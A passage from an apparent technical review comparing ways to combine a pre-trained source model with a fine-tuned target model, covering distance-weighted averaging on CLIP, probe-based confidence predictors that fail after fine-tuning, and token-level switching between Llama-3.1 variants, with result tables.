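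### Weighting by distance from the source's mistakes

Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, used the location of an input in feature space to set the weights. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the fine-tuning examples that the source model gets wrong and the target model gets right, and store their target features.
2. For a new input, measure the distance $d(x)$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in this collection, where $k$ is 0.1% of the collection's size.
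3. Average the two models' probabilities, giving the target more weight when the distance is small.

The target's weight is

$$\omega(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl((d(x)-a)/b\bigr)}$$

and the source gets the rest. Zhu and colleagues chose $a$ and $b$ by accuracy on familiar data. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.6$, an input at a distance of 0.5 gives the target a weight of 0.84, and one at 1.6 gives it 0.46. Because the test pictures they inspected ranged from 0.40 to 1.63, the target's weight ranged from about 0.86 to 0.45. Even on the most distant pictures, the method mixes the two models almost equally and never hands the decision to the source.

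The nearest pictures mostly showed closely related species, such as different kinds of newts or butterflies, that the target had learned to tell apart. The most distant included tattoos, cartoons and sketches. Distance to all the fine-tuning examples worked less well, because the source already classifies 68.3% of ImageNet correctly, so closeness to an ordinary example doesn't indicate that the source will fail.

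The method does not use confidence to set the weight, but it averages probabilities, so a confident model still has more influence on the answer than an unsure one.

The table gives percentage accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16. The two switching rules use the source model for pictures that a detector marks as unfamiliar and the target model for all others.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted collections |
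|---|---|---|
| Source model | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| Target model | 81.3 | 53.7 |
| Switching on the target's confidence | 81.5 | 57.3 |
| Switching on distance to all fine-tuning examples | 80.8 | 58.4 |
| Average of probabilities, target's weight 0.5 | 82.2 | 60.2 |
| Average of probabilities, target's weight 0.3 | 78.6 | 61.8 |
| Average weighted by distance from source's mistakes | 82.3 | 61.8 |
| Average of model weights, target's share 0.6 | 82.4 | 61.9 |

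Distance weighting was as accurate on shifted pictures as the best fixed average of probabilities, without that average's loss on ImageNet. Weight averaging, in the last row, matches it on both measures with a single network and the same mixture for every picture. Zhu and colleagues report a larger advantage over weight averaging because they chose its mixture on familiar data, which led to a larger share for the target and only 60.6% accuracy on shifted pictures. The benefit of distance weighting here is that a developer can tune it on familiar data, although weight averaging can reach the same accuracy.

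It did slightly better than weight averaging on two other tests. For networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL, it scored 98.4%, the same as the source, while weight averaging scored 97.8%. On Entity-30, which tests unfamiliar varieties of 30 broad categories, it scored 72.7% and weight averaging scored 71.9%.

Choosing between the models based on the target's confidence did worse on shifted pictures than always using the source. A confidence threshold that assigns 95% of familiar pictures to the target also assigns it many shifted ones, and it doesn't use the source's predictions. Oh and colleagues' rule avoids both problems because it compares the two models on each picture. The two papers used different fine-tuned networks, so the size of the rule's advantage is uncertain.

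All these methods need a source that can already do the task to some extent, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Both models must also choose from the same answers, so the methods do not work when the target has a new head with different classes. The CLIP tests used only classes included in fine-tuning, so they do not show whether choosing by entropy would favor the source on classes that fine-tuning left out.

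### Confidence read from a model's internal states

A developer can also train a small network to predict from a model's internal states whether an answer is right. P M, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, found that such a predictor can fail on new data after fine-tuning. Their system checks values, such as names and dates, that another program extracted from business documents. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, marks where each value appears on the page, and the predictor estimates whether the marked location is right.

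The researchers compared the original model with a version fine-tuned by low-rank updates. To test whether the internal states still contained the information needed to separate right locations from wrong ones, they fitted linear predictors on familiar documents and applied them to FormNLU, a dataset of unfamiliar forms. They then refitted the predictors on labelled FormNLU examples and tested them on other FormNLU examples. The table gives the AUROC for separating right locations from wrong ones.

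| Signal | Original model, familiar fit | Original model, refitted | Fine-tuned model, familiar fit | Fine-tuned model, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states, middle layer | 0.846 | 0.917 | 0.493 | 0.911 |
| Output probabilities | 0.556 | 0.542 | 0.634 | 0.650 |
| Match with text on the page | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.797 | 0.799 |

After fine-tuning, the predictor fitted on familiar documents did no better than guessing. The refitted one scored 0.911, so the information was still there, but in a different direction from the one the old predictor used. About 120 labelled examples from the new collection raised the AUROC of the full predictor, which uses all these signals, from 0.641 to 0.905.

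The text match performed better. It uses separate software to read the words inside the marked location and compare them with the extracted value, so its success is not evidence that agreement with the source model would work as well.

The comparison with the original model is also less clear than it looks in the table. That model found the right location for only 1.9% of the FormNLU values, compared with 58.6% after fine-tuning, so the two predictors had very different errors to detect. A second collection gives a fairer comparison because the models' accuracies were closer, at 42% for the original and 70% for the fine-tuned one. On that collection, adding internal features to the output probabilities raised AUROC from 0.545 to 0.772 for the original model but lowered it from 0.714 to 0.697 for the fine-tuned one. P M and colleagues note that they have not shown that the change in direction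 causes the failure.

These results are a reason not to trust a complex confidence predictor outside the data used to fit it. They are weaker evidence against the rules tested on CLIP, which fit only a temperature for each model and then compare output probabilities, because a single temperature has fewer ways to depend on features that change with the data.

### Switching between language models

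A system can switch models partway through an answer. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose which of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B should write the next 50 tokens: the original pre-trained model, a version tuned on instructions, or one aligned by further training. To create the training data, they had each version continue a partial answer, finished each continuation 32 times with randomly chosen models, and recorded which version led to the best average score.

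The table gives scores on three of the 18 tests. Higher scores are better. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and AbstainQA tests whether it declines questions it cannot answer.

| Test | Source | Instruction-tuned | Aligned | Merged logits | Trained switcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 10.4 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 9.1 | 39.2 |
| AbstainQA | 62.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 | 12.9 | 74.2 |
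| Poetry | 24.6 | 49.5 | 77.7 | 53.8 | 70.3 |

On 16 of the 18 tests, at least one way of combining the models beat each individual version. Merging their logits often did badly, so averaging outputs, which worked for CLIP, won't necessarily work for generated text. The switcher learned from scored answers to similar tasks, not from the models' confidence, so its success shows that the models have complementary strengths but not that their confidence can be used to choose between them.

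Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, do use confidence, but in the opposite direction. One of their rules takes the next word from the source model when that model's highest next-word probability is below a threshold, and from the aligned model otherwise. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) lists a similar rule that uses the source model when its highest probability is low relative to the aligned model's.

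Wang and colleagues choose between the two models to get more varied answers. In their preliminary test, ten answers from the source model to the same request had about eight distinct meanings on average, compared with fewer than three for the aligned model, although the aligned model's answers were much better. Their best rule for choosing between the models improved a combined measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternative. When someone asks for a holiday destination, a model's low confidence may only mean that there are many good answers, so it is not a reason to distrust that model.
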